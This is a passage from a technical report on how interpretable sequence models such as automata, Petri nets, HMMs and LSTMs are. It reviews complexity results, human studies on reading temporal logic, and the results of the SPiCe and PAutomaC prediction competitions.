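Most of the sequence models in this report have a constrained form, such as the fixed window of an n-gram model or the nested blocks of the Inductive Miner's nets. Whether a constraint helps interpretability depends on the domain. A clerk may know that a payment can never come before an approval, and can check whether a net follows that rule. Spectral learning constrains the rank of a matrix, and people in the business are unlikely to have a view on what the rank should be.

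### What the reader wants to do

Hammerschmidt and colleagues attributed the interpretability of automata to four properties. First, people can draw an automaton as a graph. Second, its computation is transparent, because every symbol triggers the same kind of step and a person can check each step. Third, it is generative, so people can sample sequences from it to see what it describes. Fourth, its theory is well understood, so people can apply what they already know from designing systems.

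Only some of these properties distinguish automata from other sequence models. HMMs and LSTMs also generate sequences, and the theory of HMMs is old and extensive. It matters more that an automaton can be drawn and its computation followed step by step, but a drawing becomes less helpful as the automaton grows.

Case studies by Hammerschmidt and colleagues show that people use automata in different ways. In one, researchers drew a state machine of a printer's control software, and deadlocks showed up as thinly connected strands of states at the edge of the drawing, which a viewer could spot without understanding every state. In another, researchers checked an automaton built from gene activity against biologists' knowledge of the yeast cell cycle. Software engineers can also use a program called a model checker to find out whether a condition will eventually hold. Nobody then has to look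 at the automaton, so its size affects the computation more than the engineer's work. Hammerschmidt and colleagues conclude that interpretation depends on the user's needs and intentions and is not a feature of the model itself.

If that is right, the way to find out whether a model is interpretable is to try it on users. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something to people in terms they can understand. They object that most researchers rely on a feeling that they will know it when they see it, and they describe three ways of doing better:

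- An application-grounded evaluation uses real people and their real task. One could test whether process analysts find more faults with a Petri net than without it.
- A human-grounded evaluation uses people and a simpler task. In forward simulation, participants get the model and an input and must work out the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what change to the input would change the output.
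- A functionally grounded evaluation uses no people, only a stand-in such as the number of states. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once tests with people have confirmed that the stand-in is a good one.

Lipton's terms can be measured by testing people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), for example, measures a formula's simulatability by how often people choose its correct output, and its decomposability by how often they correctly answer questions about what happens when one variable changes. Tax and colleagues ran no such test, so their remarks about interpretability are judgements about types of models.

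### Counting states and arcs

Size is the most common stand-in for interpretability. For automata this usually means the number of states, which leaves out the arcs, and there can be far more of those. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) combines 98 patterns for recognising malicious network traffic into one automaton with 30,590 states and 2,752,238 arcs, about 90 for each state. Process miners treat simplicity as a separate quality from fitness and precision, and usually measure it by counting the places, transitions and arcs in a Petri net.

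These counts can compare two automata or two Petri nets, but they work badly across types. The Petri net for ten parallel steps has only 20 arcs, while the equivalent automaton has 1,024 states and 5,120 arcs. The net is quicker to read, but to follow a run through it, a reader has to keep track of ten tokens at once, which can be arranged in 1,024 ways. To follow the same run through the automaton, the reader only has to remember the current state.

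A large automaton can also describe something very simple. The rule that the tenth symbol from the end must be an a fits in one sentence, but a deterministic automaton needs at least 1,024 states to apply it, because its states have to record which of the last ten symbols were a's. Cuartas Granada and colleagues use such languages to argue that an automaton is not always a good explanation of its own behaviour.

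Tracing a prediction does not always explain it, even in a small automaton. In one of their examples, an automaton accepts the word bbbbb. It reaches an accepting state after two symbols and stays there, which suggests that the first two b's are the reason. They are sufficient, but so is the third b alone, since the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a b in that position. A trace shows what happened on one input, but finding out which symbols were necessary requires comparing it with what would have happened on other inputs.

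### The cost of computing an explanation

Another approach measures how much computation it takes to answer such questions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. For a given question, they call one kind of model strictly more interpretable than another if answering the question falls within some complexity class for the first and is hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second. They compare decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), perceptrons (simple linear models) and neural networks with several layers.

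| Question about one decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in missing inputs lead to "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

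"Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder than NP. The results match the common view that neural networks are the least interpretable of the three, except that perceptrons do no better than neural networks on the last question. Whether decision diagrams or perceptrons rank higher depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, which many people regard as the standard example of an interpretable model.

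Barceló and colleagues do not present this as the definitive meaning of interpretability. Their results concern the worst case, and all their questions are about single decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to a model's overall logic. The distinction between local and global interpretability is much like the one between traceable models and models that are comprehensible as a whole.

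For deterministic automata, Cuartas Granada and colleagues give a simple method. It starts with all the symbols of the word fixed and frees them one at a time, so that any symbol could stand in that position. If the automaton's decision still cannot change, the position stays free; otherwise the method restores the symbol. The symbols that remain form a minimal explanation, meaning that none can be dropped, although a different explanation might be shorter. For an automaton with m states, a word of n symbols and an alphabet of size |Σ|, the method takes time of order |Σ|mn².

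The same method can explain a prediction. In a deterministic probabilistic automaton, the most probable next symbol depends only on the state, so one can treat the states that predict a given symbol c as accepting and the others as rejecting. For 5,000 states, 24 activities and a prefix of ten symbols, the formula gives 12 million steps, which is little work for a computer. The method also works for n-gram tables and AKOM, because their predictions depend only on the last few symbols.

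Explanations that are quick to compute can still be hard to use. Cuartas Granada and colleagues found an average of 50 minimal explanations per word across their experiments, with a mean length of 11 symbols. They measured how fast the method ran but did not test whether people found the results meaningful.

Weighted automata require a different kind of question, since they return a number. A popular answer is SHAP, which divides the output of a model among the parts of its input. The share of symbol i in a sequence of n symbols is

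φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other symbols and v(S) is the expected output if one knows only the symbols in S. For 20 symbols there are 524,288 such sets, so adding them up directly soon becomes impractical.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, point out that several researchers had used weighted automata to explain neural networks, assuming without a formal argument that the automata were more transparent. They provide a formal argument by proving that SHAP takes only polynomial time for weighted automata if the unknown symbols follow a Markov chain. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, consider unknown symbols that follow an HMM. For weighted automata, the calculation still takes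 polynomial time if the unknown symbols are replaced with a fixed reference sequence or drawn without regard to the known ones, but it becomes intractable if they must be consistent with the known ones, as in the original version of SHAP. All three versions are hard for recurrent neural networks with the simple ReLU activation function.

This is a real difference between weighted automata and neural networks, but it has little to do with whether a person can understand the model. The theorems hold for every weighted automaton, whatever the signs of its weights. Marzouk and de la Higuera also note that weighted automata are equivalent to a type of linear recurrent network. Such a network could have a thousand units and still count as interpretable by this measure, because linearity makes the calculation efficient. The theorems also concern the value of a whole sequence. The probability of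 a next symbol is a ratio of two such values, so the theorems do not automatically apply to it.

### One distribution in two forms

An example with a single symbol, a, shows why negative weights are so hard to read. The automaton has two states. One starts with weight 1/3 and multiplies it by 0.8 at each a, and the other starts with weight −1/3 and multiplies it by 0.5. At the end the two weights are added, so a sequence of n a's has the value

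f(aⁿ) = (0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) / 3

The values are never negative and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution. It gives 0.1 to a, 0.13 to a,a and 0.129 to a,a,a. But nothing in the process corresponds to starting in a state with weight minus one third.

Another two-state automaton has exactly the same distribution. It starts in a first phase, where it produces an a and then stays with probability 0.8 or moves to a second phase with probability 0.2. In the second phase, it produces another a or stops, each with probability 0.5. The probability of a,a is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.13, as before. A reader could recognise the two phases as, say, waiting and finishing. The two automata have the same size and make identical predictions, so any difference in how interpretable they are must come from their form.

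Every weighted automaton has infinitely many equivalent forms. For any invertible matrix B, replacing αᵀ by αᵀB, each A by B⁻¹AB and β by B⁻¹β leaves the value of every string unchanged, because the Bs cancel. Spectral learning finds one of these forms through a singular value decomposition, which does not favour states that mean something to a person. The result cannot always be converted into a finite automaton whose weights are all probabilities, because some distributions have a finite weighted automaton but none of this kind.

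### Eight models under each definition

The table applies the definitions to eight models. The columns for tracing a prediction and understanding the whole model use the thresholds of Tax and colleagues, which correspond roughly to the two forms of Lipton's simulatability. The column for meaningful parts represents Lipton's decomposability, and the column for a single training result represents his algorithmic transparency. The table omits Rudin's definition because it depends on the domain, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's because it requires tests with people.

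| Model | Trace one prediction | Understand the whole | Meaningful parts | Single training result | Generates sequences | Explanations in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-state automaton | yes | yes | yes | depends on method | yes | yes |
| 5,000-state automaton | yes | no | depends on method | depends on method | yes | yes |
| 5-gram table, 24 activities | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
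| AKOM | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tangled Petri net | often needs a program | no | mostly | depends on method | if it has probabilities | not in general |
| Two-state HMM | with arithmetic | yes | if one can name the states | no | yes | some versions of SHAP |
| Weighted automaton with negative weights | numbers without reasons | no | no | yes, if spectral | not reliably | some versions of SHAP |
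| LSTM | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

The 5,000-state automaton has "depends on method" under "meaningful parts" because what a state means depends on how it was made. If a state stands for the last few symbols, a reader can tell what it means from its label. If an algorithm created the state by merging nodes of a prefix tree, the reader knows at first only that the merged prefixes had similar continuations.

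A tangled Petri net is harder to interpret than its reputation suggests. A reader can follow a prefix by moving tokens through the net by hand, but only if the prefix fits the net. Otherwise, a program has to align the two and may have to choose between equally good alignments. Finding out why the net made a prediction can therefore be harder than with AKOM, which needs at most four look-ups when k = 4. Explanations can also take a lot of computation, because converting the net into an automaton may produce an exponentially larger model.

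The two-state HMM is small enough to understand as a whole, but its predictions rarely have a simple reason. After ten symbols, the hidden states could have followed 1,024 paths, and the forward algorithm sums over all of them. Often the best explanation is that the whole prefix made one state more likely than the other.

Spectral learning, which Tax and colleagues group with the interpretable methods, produces models like the weighted automaton in the table. Its strengths are repeatable training and SHAP values that take little compute, but neither helps a person read the model. There is a stronger case for calling the HMM interpretable, but they class it as machine learning. Their labels reflect the aims of the fields more than the properties of the models.

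The accuracy apparently lost to interpretability in the 2018 comparison depends on how interpretability is defined. If a traceable model is enough, AKOM qualifies, and practically no accuracy is lost. If the states must have readable labels, the window-based automaton qualifies, with an error 1% to 8% above the best. If the model must be a process diagram, the best discovered nets have between 1.4 and 2.2 times the error of the best model. It is also unclear how readable these nets are, because Tax and colleagues neither report their size nor test whether people can understand them.

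## Whether people understand automata, process diagrams and formulas

Most experiments on whether people can read formal models of sequences have used formulas in temporal logic. Like an automaton, such a formula allows some sequences and rules out others. Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) combine ordinary logical connectives with operators for time, such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) adds quantities and time limits. For example, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Robotics researchers learn formulas like these from recorded behaviour and often call them interpretable, as other researchers do with learned automata.

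In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that claimed interpretability. Three cited work from the social sciences to support this claim, and none had asked anyone other than the authors to interpret a formula.

### Checking a robot's plans

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case showed a starting position in a grid version of capture the flag and STL rules for the blue team's movements. Participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey them. The rules were short, between 17 and 49 symbols, and appeared as a formula, as indented English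 text or as a decision tree.

On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the 60 cases, so a person who always answered "valid" could expect to score 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. More often than not, they were right when the rules guaranteed a win, but they also answered "valid" more often than not when the rules allowed a loss, which is the dangerous mistake in a real safety check.

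People did no better with the English text, although they preferred it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation. Knowing formal methods helped somewhat (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28), but the 13 participants who knew them were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether working through examples would help, with 55 participants. In a simpler game, one agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps while keeping its distance from stationary opponents. There were ten cases and only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid". A control group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw routes that obeyed the rules, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program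 rejected any route that broke the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but Hurley and colleagues consider such scores unacceptable for most real uses of automation. The scores were higher than in the first experiment, but the score expected from guessing was also higher because there were two possible answers instead of three.

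Without feedback, 34% of the routes participants drew broke the rules. Yet when the rules left room for a loss, participants who wrongly answered "valid" were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They seem to have understood the rules well enough to follow them and found ways to win, but missed the way to lose. This is close to the difference between tracing a model on one sequence and understanding it as a whole, and participants had much more trouble understanding the whole.

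### Explaining and writing formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) split the understanding of LTL into three tasks: checking whether a given sequence satisfies a formula, explaining a formula in English, and writing a formula for an English sentence. After a preliminary round with 90 students, they tested 57 students on an applied logic course, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students from a later year who explained their reasoning aloud.

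*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a second study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, added a version of the logic for sequences that end. This version naturally suits event logs, and process miners use it. The participants included students on a course about self-programming agents, people recruited through a research symposium on these logics, and beginners on an embedded systems course. The beginners took their first test after reading the textbook but before any lecture on LTL.

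| Share of answers with errors | Check a sequence | Explain a formula | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students of self-programming agents | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 24 people from the symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners | 27% | 48% | 66% |

In the first three rows, the figures for checking a sequence include only answers that showed an identifiable misconception. The groups also answered different questions, so the rows can only be compared roughly. But in every row, checking one sequence is the easiest task and writing a formula is the hardest. Experts make fewer errors, but the order of difficulty is the same for them.

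Some of the misconceptions concern very small formulas. "Red until green" requires green to come on eventually, but half of the 57 logic students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud missed this when explaining formulas. In a business process, the same mistake would lead someone to believe that "pending until approved" permits a case that nobody ever approves. Others thought that red had to go off when green came on, which the formula does not require. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutor based on the researchers' catalogue of misconceptions.

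These results weaken one argument for automata, that an engineer can use a model checker to check the properties of a large automaton instead of reading it. Many model checkers require those properties to be written in temporal logic, and writing such formulas is the task that people did worst. If a formula does not mean what the engineer intended, the model checker will check the wrong property, and the result will not reveal the mistake.

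### State machines and process diagrams

These error rates may not apply to automata, because a graph may be easier to read than a formula. Direct tests would settle this, but few exist, and most concern machines that people designed. For example, Felderer and Herrmann (2018) ran a controlled experiment on how easy it is to understand the behaviour diagrams that software engineers use to derive test cases.

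*Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* (Swaib, Bainomugisha and colleagues, 2025) compared the two notations as ways for end users to tell a robot what to do. Participants rated both above 3 on a five-point scale for comprehensibility, with a negligible difference, and found state machines marginally more usable. Ratings are weak evidence of understanding, though, since Siu's participants with experience of formal methods felt sure even when they were wrong.

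Morazán, Fields and colleagues (2025) report in *Visual Execution and Validation of Finite-State Machines and Pushdown Automata* that students of automata theory struggle to determine why a nondeterministic machine accepts or rejects a word. Such a machine can take several paths through the same word, and students have to consider all of them. The researchers built a tool that displays every possible computation step by step. Deterministic automata avoid this problem, but it is worse in hidden Markov models because their paths also have probabilities.

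The evidence on state machines extracted by programs rather than designed by people comes mainly from software engineering. Developers at an automotive supplier found state machines mined from source code understandable and useful when they could control the level of detail. But variables and functions in source code already have names, unlike the merged states of a learned automaton.

Researchers have studied process diagrams more thoroughly. Reijers and Mendling (2011) gave students from three universities questions about realistic business process models, and found that characteristics of both the model and the reader affected understanding, though the reader's seemed to matter more. If that holds for discovered nets too, counting places and arcs leaves out the larger influence on how readable a net is. A diagram that an experienced analyst reads easily may also be of little use to the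 clerk whose work it describes.

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests how well people given a learned probabilistic automaton can predict its next symbol, or that compares them with people given a count table or an explained neural network. This would be an ordinary, inexpensive forward simulation test. For now, the claim that people understand learned automata rests mostly on the form of the models and on case reports.

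### Seeing how a simple model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how transparency affects users, though not with sequence models. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the fixed numbers, for example $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. Because the predictions were practically the same in every condition, any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

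In the first experiment, 998 people had to guess what the model would predict before they saw its answer. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model guessed best, while those who saw all the workings of the eight-feature model guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no workings. The larger sequence models in this comparison all contain far more than eight numbers.

Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done well to follow it closely on ordinary apartments. People who saw the simple model's workings reported slightly more confidence in it (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale) than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely.

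Transparency also made some errors harder to catch. The model predicted far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned that there was a model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, it came back, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. The visible numbers probably distracted participants from the apartment itself.

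These participants were members of the public using a linear model for one task, so the effect may not carry over to a process analyst with a Petri net. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a person who can follow a model's calculation will also notice when the model is wrong. An analyst following tokens through a net could similarly overlook something odd about the case.

Transparency helped the researchers more than it helped their participants. The researchers could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, and they used this to construct an apartment on which it would fail. They knew what the numbers meant and were looking for a weakness.

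### Faults in a printer controller

Trained engineers have found faults in a learned state machine in much the same way. In *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015) learned a model of the Engine Status Manager, a software component in Océ's printers and copiers. Their program sent inputs to the component, observed its responses and revised the model until it could find no more discrepancies, which took around 60 million queries. They also built a model directly from the software and showed that the two were equivalent, so the learned model represented the component accurately.

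Hammerschmidt and colleagues report that inspecting the drawing revealed deadlocks that were hard to see in the raw data and helped identify bugs the developers had not known about. This is a better result than a high rating or a correct quiz answer, because the reader learned something true and useful about a real system.

The machine has 3,410 states and 77 inputs. If every input is possible in every state, it has 262,570 transitions, too many to read one by one. The engineers did not need to, because the deadlocks stood out in the drawing as thinly connected strands. The drawing would have helped much less if the fault had been one wrong arrow in the dense middle of the graph. A losing plan in capture the flag has no such visible sign in the formula, so Siu's participants had to construct it in their heads.

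Recognising the strands as deadlocks also required knowledge of the controller's design. The case shows that experts can find some faults by looking at a very large automaton, but not how often they succeed, because there is no count of the faults the engineers missed. No second team looked for the same faults with logs and ordinary tests, so the two approaches can't be compared. It is also unclear whether a model learned from a hospital's or a bank's records would be as useful. The printer model reproduced a deterministic program exactly, whereas an automaton learned from an event log is an estimate, and an odd strand of states may come from a few unusual records or a bad merge.

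## The 2016 competition on predicting the next symbol

Tax and colleagues tested only one grammar inference method, apparently without tuning it. Two years earlier, Balle and colleagues, who work in that field, had run a competition called SPiCe (Sequence PredIction ChallengE), in which entrants chose and tuned their own models. The competition accepted any method, including neural networks. Of the 82 participants who registered, 26 submitted predictions for at least one problem, and nine teams finished all 15.

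### The problems and the rules

Seven problems used real data. Five came from language: English verbs and English text (both split into letters), words from image captions, Spanish sentences reduced to parts of speech, and spelling corrections from Twitter. The other two came from protein families.

In three of the four synthetic problems, a point moves around a circle in steps of fixed length. The circle is divided into two or four equal arcs, and the probabilities of the symbols depend on which arc the point is in. The step is an irrational fraction of the circle, so the order of the arcs never settles into a repeating cycle, and no model with finitely many states can track it exactly. The fourth problem came from a generator of random automata built for the 2012 PAutomaC competition.

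Another four datasets were partly synthetic. Two came from a software-engineering challenge. The organisers made the other two by learning automata from the English verbs and the English text, then generating new sequences from those automata. They learned these with ALERGIA, a classic state-merging algorithm from 1994 that uses a statistical test to decide whether to merge two states.

Until the competition ended, the teams did not know which data were artificial. They ranked up to five possible next symbols for each prefix, and their answers to each problem were scored from 0 to 1 using NDCG at 5. Teams could practise on a public test set as often as they liked. They had only one attempt at the private test set, which decided the teams' final ranking, and the server revealed each prefix only after the team had answered the previous one.

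### The ranking

A second account, *Results of the Sequence Prediction Competition (SPiCe)* (Balle, Eyraud and colleagues, 2016), lists the leading teams' methods and their scores on each kind of data. The last two columns below are sums of those scores.

| Place | Methods | Total (out of 15) | Real data (out of 7) | Synthetic or partly synthetic (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LSTM with features from formal-language theory | 10.45 | 4.50 | 5.95 |
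| 2 | Three kinds of neural network, weighted n-gram | 10.02 | 4.19 | 5.83 |
| 3 | n-gram, spectral learning, recurrent network, boosted trees | 9.96 | 4.08 | 5.87 |
| 4 | Spectral learning, n-gram | 9.41 | 3.52 | 5.89 |
| 5 | Spectral learning, tuned | 9.18 | 3.50 | 5.68 |
| 6 | n-gram (n = 3 or 4) | 9.02 | 3.49 | 5.54 |
| 7 | State merging | 8.95 | 3.34 | 5.61 |
| 8 | LSTM | 8.95 | 3.82 | 5.13 |
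| – | 3-gram baseline | 8.63 | about 3.3 | about 5.3 |

The top three teams all used neural networks. Liza and Grześ came fourth, with the best score of any team that didn't use one. But almost all of the winner's lead over them came from the real data. On the eight problems with an artificial component, they were 0.07 behind the winner and ahead of the other three teams in the table that used neural networks. The eighth-placed LSTM ranked fourth on the real data but did worse than the 3-gram baseline on the artificial problems. Neural networks would have compared much less favourably in a competition with only artificial problems.

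Even on real data, some of the improvement over the baseline was possible without a neural network. *Sequence Prediction Using Neural Network Classifiers* (Zhao, 2016) reports the individual scores of the second-placed team's models on the public test sets. The 3-gram baseline scored 8.67, an LSTM 9.33, and a weighted average of five count tables, for n from 2 to 6, 9.24. The team's best single model, at 9.80, was a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without any memory, which received the last 15 symbols. The count tables improved on the baseline by about half as much as this network did. Like AKOM in the 2018 comparison, they did well by combining several history lengths.

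The label "state merging" for seventh place is misleading, because the team submitted automata for only four problems and n-gram or spectral models for the other eleven, according to a table in *Flexible State-Merging for Learning (P)DFAs in Python* (Hammerschmidt, Loos and colleagues, 2016). The team explains there that it entered mainly to test a software package. Its single ALERGIA automata, which it barely tuned, would have scored 7.90 in total, less than the 3-gram baseline.

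### The winning network

An LSTM can in principle remember a symbol from much earlier in a sequence, but it has to learn to do so, and the information ends up somewhere in its weights. The winning team, Shibata and Heinz, gave their network an explicit record of such distant symbols, as they describe in *Predicting Sequential Data with LSTMs augmented with SP2*.

The idea came from strictly piecewise languages, which forbid certain symbols from occurring in a certain order, however far apart they are. Linguists use these languages to describe sound patterns. In Sarcee, an indigenous language of North America, some pairs of s-like sounds can occur in a word in one order but not in the other.

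If the forbidden sequences are all pairs, it is enough to track which symbols have already occurred. For example, enforcing a rule that b never comes after a only requires tracking whether a has occurred. An automaton with two states can do this for one symbol, so an alphabet of 20 symbols needs 20 such automata. A single automaton that did the same job could need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states.

The record is a list with a 1 for each symbol that has occurred in the prefix and a 0 for each that has not. With the alphabet a to e, the prefix a,d,a,c,d gives 1,0,1,1,0. The set version of the window-based automaton stores the same information, but only for the symbols in its window. In the winning design, a two-layer LSTM processes the prefix and a separate layer processes the list. The network then joins the two results and computes the probability of each possible next symbol.

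Shibata and Heinz also trained the network without the list. The list improved the predictions significantly on some problems and made no significant difference on the rest, and they describe its overall advantage as narrow. Most of the winning score therefore probably came from the LSTM itself. However, the eighth-placed team also used an LSTM and scored 1.5 points less, so the type of model alone is a poor guide to how well it will predict. A person can read the list, but it did not make the network interpretable, because the network combines it with hundreds of unlabelled numbers.

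### Results by kind of data

Hammerschmidt and colleagues give scores for each problem, including the highest score any team achieved. Their figures for the 3-gram baseline add up to 8.60, slightly less than the official total.

| Data | 3-gram | Spectral baseline | One ALERGIA automaton | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 2 arcs | 0.843 | 0.874 | 0.841 | 0.918 |
| Circle, 2 arcs | 0.818 | 0.872 | 0.823 | 0.920 |
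| Circle, 4 arcs | 0.776 | 0.828 | 0.778 | 0.886 |
| PAutomaC generator | 0.700 | 0.575 | 0.654 | 0.811 |
| English verbs | 0.538 | 0.470 | 0.370 | 0.608 |
| English text | 0.527 | 0.361 | 0.551 | 0.810 |
| Spanish parts of speech | 0.591 | 0.535 | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| Image captions | 0.389 | 0.379 | 0.301 | 0.544 |
| Twitter spelling | 0.436 | 0.372 | 0.299 | 0.588 |
| Protein family PF13855 | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.785 |
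| Protein family PF00400 | 0.413 | 0.302 | 0.284 | 0.552 |
| Software, up to 60 symbols | 0.675 | 0.631 | 0.650 | 0.860 |
| Software, up to 11 symbols | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.929 | 0.963 |
| Automaton learned from verbs | 0.339 | 0.359 | 0.306 | 0.465 |
| Automaton learned from text | 0.251 | 0.221 | 0.265 | 0.298 |

The winner came first on all five language problems and both software problems, and second on both protein problems. The gains over the 3-gram baseline were largest for one protein family and for English text.

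Automata came closest to the best entry on the software problem with the smaller alphabet. A single ALERGIA automaton scored 0.929, which was 0.034 below the best entry. Hammerschmidt and colleagues averaged 50 automata to score 0.948 and take second place, but a reader would have to follow 50 diagrams instead of one.

On the two problems generated from learned automata, the winner had the lowest combined score of the ten leading teams, 0.60 out of 2. Liza and Grześ had the highest, 0.75. Several details count against concluding from this that automata predict best on data produced by an automaton. ALERGIA built both generators, yet its automaton did worse than the 3-gram table on the data derived from verbs. The teams in ninth and tenth place overall came second and third on these two problems. Two other teams had the same combined score to seven decimal places, which is unlikely unless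 they submitted the same rankings. The winning network was among the top two on the data from the PAutomaC generator, which also came from an automaton.

Spectral learning scored low on language partly because of computing time. Its table of prefixes and suffixes has to include long strings to capture long-range dependencies, and it soon becomes too large to process. Quattoni, Carreras and Gallé (2017), in *A Maximum Matching Algorithm for Basis Selection in Spectral Learning*, shrank the table by pairing prefixes with suffixes so that each pair forms a string from the data and no prefix or suffix appears in two pairs. They kept only the rows and columns in these pairs. In a test on English text, this reduced the table from 144,378 rows to 1,661 and the time to factorise it from 18,000 seconds to 8. The average log loss rose only from 1.735 to 1.741 bits per character.

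On SPiCe's five language problems, this method averaged 0.611, compared with 0.423 for the spectral baseline, 0.599 for the second-placed team and 0.641 for the winner. Quattoni and colleagues had an advantage because they worked after the competition, when the test sets were public. Still, their method learns the same type of model as the spectral baseline, so much of the baseline's gap to the networks evidently came from how the automaton was learned. The improved automata are no easier to read, because their weights can still be negative.

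### PAutomaC, the 2012 competition

In PAutomaC, teams instead had to estimate the probabilities of about 1,000 given strings for each problem (Verwer, Eyraud and de la Higuera, *PAUTOMAC*, 2013). The organisers compared these estimates with the true probabilities using a form of perplexity. The 48 artificial problems came from randomly built machines with 5 to 75 states. A third of the machines were deterministic probabilistic automata, a third nondeterministic ones and a third HMMs.

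Chihiro Shibata won this competition too, four years before SPiCe, but with Ryo Yoshinaka and without a neural network. They used collapsed Gibbs sampling, which begins by assigning a hidden state to every position in the training strings. The program then goes through the positions, removes one state at a time and draws a new one at random, favouring states that fit the transitions counted in the rest of the data. After many rounds, it estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j with symbol a as

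P(a, j | i) = (Cᵢₐⱼ + β) / (Cᵢ + A × N × β)

where Cᵢₐⱼ counts that transition, Cᵢ counts all transitions from i, A is the number of symbols and N the number of states. The constant β is a form of smoothing, and setting it to 1 would be the same as adding one to every count. The program saves several such samples and combines their predictions, so even the winner of a competition on learning automata did not predict from a single automaton that a person could inspect. Shibata and Yoshinaka (2012), in *Marginalizing Out Transition Probabilities for Several Subclasses of PFAs*, note that the method needs a lot of computing power.

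According to the published scores, Gibbs sampling was best on 34 of the 48 problems. A team led by David Llorens, using an improved version of the state-merging algorithm ALERGIA, was best on 11. Nine of those 11 were among the 16 problems generated from deterministic automata, the kind of model that state merging learns.

The gap between state merging and Gibbs sampling was often tiny compared with their lead over count tables. On one PAutomaC problem, generated by a deterministic automaton with 63 states, the true distribution had a perplexity of 62.81. State merging and Gibbs sampling both reached 62.82, while spectral learning reached 100.68, variable-length n-grams 120.57 and the 3-gram baseline 157.79. SPiCe's real data did not come from randomly wired automata like this one. None of the five teams that scored points in PAutomaC used a neural network, so the competition does not show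 how networks would have done on data from such automata.

State merging has improved since then. In tests published in 2025, the software package *FlexFringe* achieved significantly better results on the PAutomaC data than a default implementation. In a separate test on detecting anomalies in software logs, it became competitive with a neural network after learning smaller automata. Although these automata were smaller, they were harder to interpret because merging had made their structure more convoluted.

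PAutomaC also included real data, for which nobody knew the true probabilities. The organisers instead used probabilities from a 3-gram model trained on the complete datasets, and hoped that this would not bias the results much. The teams that scored best on these data used n-grams, even teams that had used more complex methods on the artificial problems. Verwer and colleagues concluded that using the 3-gram probabilities had biased the evaluation, and left the real data out of their analysis.

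## Business process logs in 2026

Neither competition used business process logs, although process miners have the clearest practical need for models that people can read. But most of their research on predicting the next step has moved to neural networks. In 2026, two studies compared neural networks with simple count tables on public event logs and found a much smaller gap than a decade of papers had suggested.

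### From readable automata to language models

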